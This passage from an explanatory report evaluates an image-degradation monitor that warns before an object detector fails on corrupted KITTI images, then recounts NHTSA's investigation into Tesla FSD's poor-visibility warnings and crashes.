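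Aher applied each kind of damage to KITTI images, raising the severity from none to the maximum in steps of 0.1, and ran YOLOv8n, a standard object detector, on the same images at every step. The monitor gave a warning when the index fell below 0.8. Aher counted the detector as having failed when its mean average precision was more than 20% below its value on clean images. The lead is the severity at failure minus the severity at the warning.

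| Damage | Lead in severity | Correlation of index with detector precision |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Snow | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| Fog | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Covered lens | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Low light | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Motion blur | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Glare | No failure | 0.89 |
| Wrong exposure | No failure | 0.90 |
| Dark corners (vignetting) | No failure | 0.75 |
| Sensor noise | No failure | 0.73 |
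| Out of focus | No failure | −0.91 |

The monitor warned before all seven failures, with an average lead of 0.47. Three common image-quality scores and the detector's own confidence gave no advance warning. Measuring how far an image's features were from those of clean images, a check closer to the embedding distances described earlier, gave an average lead of 0.19.

The lead can't be read as a warning time, because fog may take half an hour to thicken by 0.5, while a lorry's spray can cover a lens in a fraction of a second. To find out whether a driver would have enough warning, Aher would need recordings in which the damage develops at a realistic speed.

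The monitor also gave a warning for the five kinds of damage that never made the detector fail, even at full strength. Of the four cases, this is the one where the images have changed but perception is still acceptable, here by the 20% standard. A driver would consider at least some of those warnings false alarms.

Part of the lead may come from an oversensitive monitor. A lead of 0.9 for compression means the warning came at a severity of 0.1 or less. At a severity of 0.1, the formula gives an index of about 0.92, well above the threshold of 0.8, so the network must have overestimated the damage. The reported measures don't include a false-alarm rate on clean images, which would show how serious a drawback this sensitivity is.

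The correlation is particularly low for a covered lens, at 0.25. Aher's explanation is that the index rates any cover as a high risk, while the detector's precision falls only if the cover hides a labelled object. This is a fair reason to warn about a dirty lens before anything goes wrong, but it also makes the size of the alarm a poor guide to how many objects the detector is missing at that moment.

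On real photographs of bad weather, without further training, the network told fog, rain and snow apart with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. The photographs had no severity measurements, so they provided no test of the index's accuracy. Because the monitor examines each image separately, it would miss a frozen frame.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires an attentive driver. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when poor visibility degraded the camera system and warn the driver. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating this "degradation detection system" in October 2024. Four crashes prompted the investigation, including one in which a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian,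 according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

NHTSA closed this first stage on 18 March 2026. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In several, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that NHTSA is examining six more crashes that may be related.

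In these crashes, the image was degraded, the perception system made an error and no alarm came in time, which is the most dangerous of the four cases. A test that scores single frames would still count an alert just before impact as a success, which is another reason to measure what happens after the alarm.

Tesla began to develop an update to the system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. When NHTSA wrote its summary, it did not know when the update had reached customers or which cars had it. Tesla has said publicly that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

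The nine crashes can't be used to calculate recall or a false-positive rate, because nobody has published how often the system warned drivers in good time, how often it warned them without cause, or how often FSD drove safely through glare without a warning. Nine may also be an undercount, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying such crashes consistently.

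NHTSA has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which can lead to a recall but does not mean NHTSA has decided on one. On 2 July 2026 it sent Tesla a further list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The list has 24 items, with answers due by 12 August, according to Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*. In one item, NHTSA asks Tesla to justify changing its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing the sound. A silent yellow alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers can also miss it more easily when the warning is correct.

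In October 2026, Digital Trends reported that the analysis was continuing and covered 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and the updated one.

NHTSA's summary does not disclose how Tesla's software detects degradation. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page are either fully redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction. The crashes show how difficult it is to recognise poor visibility in time, particularly when glare or fog can affect several cameras at once. Because there is no public record of whether Tesla uses histogram correlation or cosine distance, the crashes are not evidence that either method failed.
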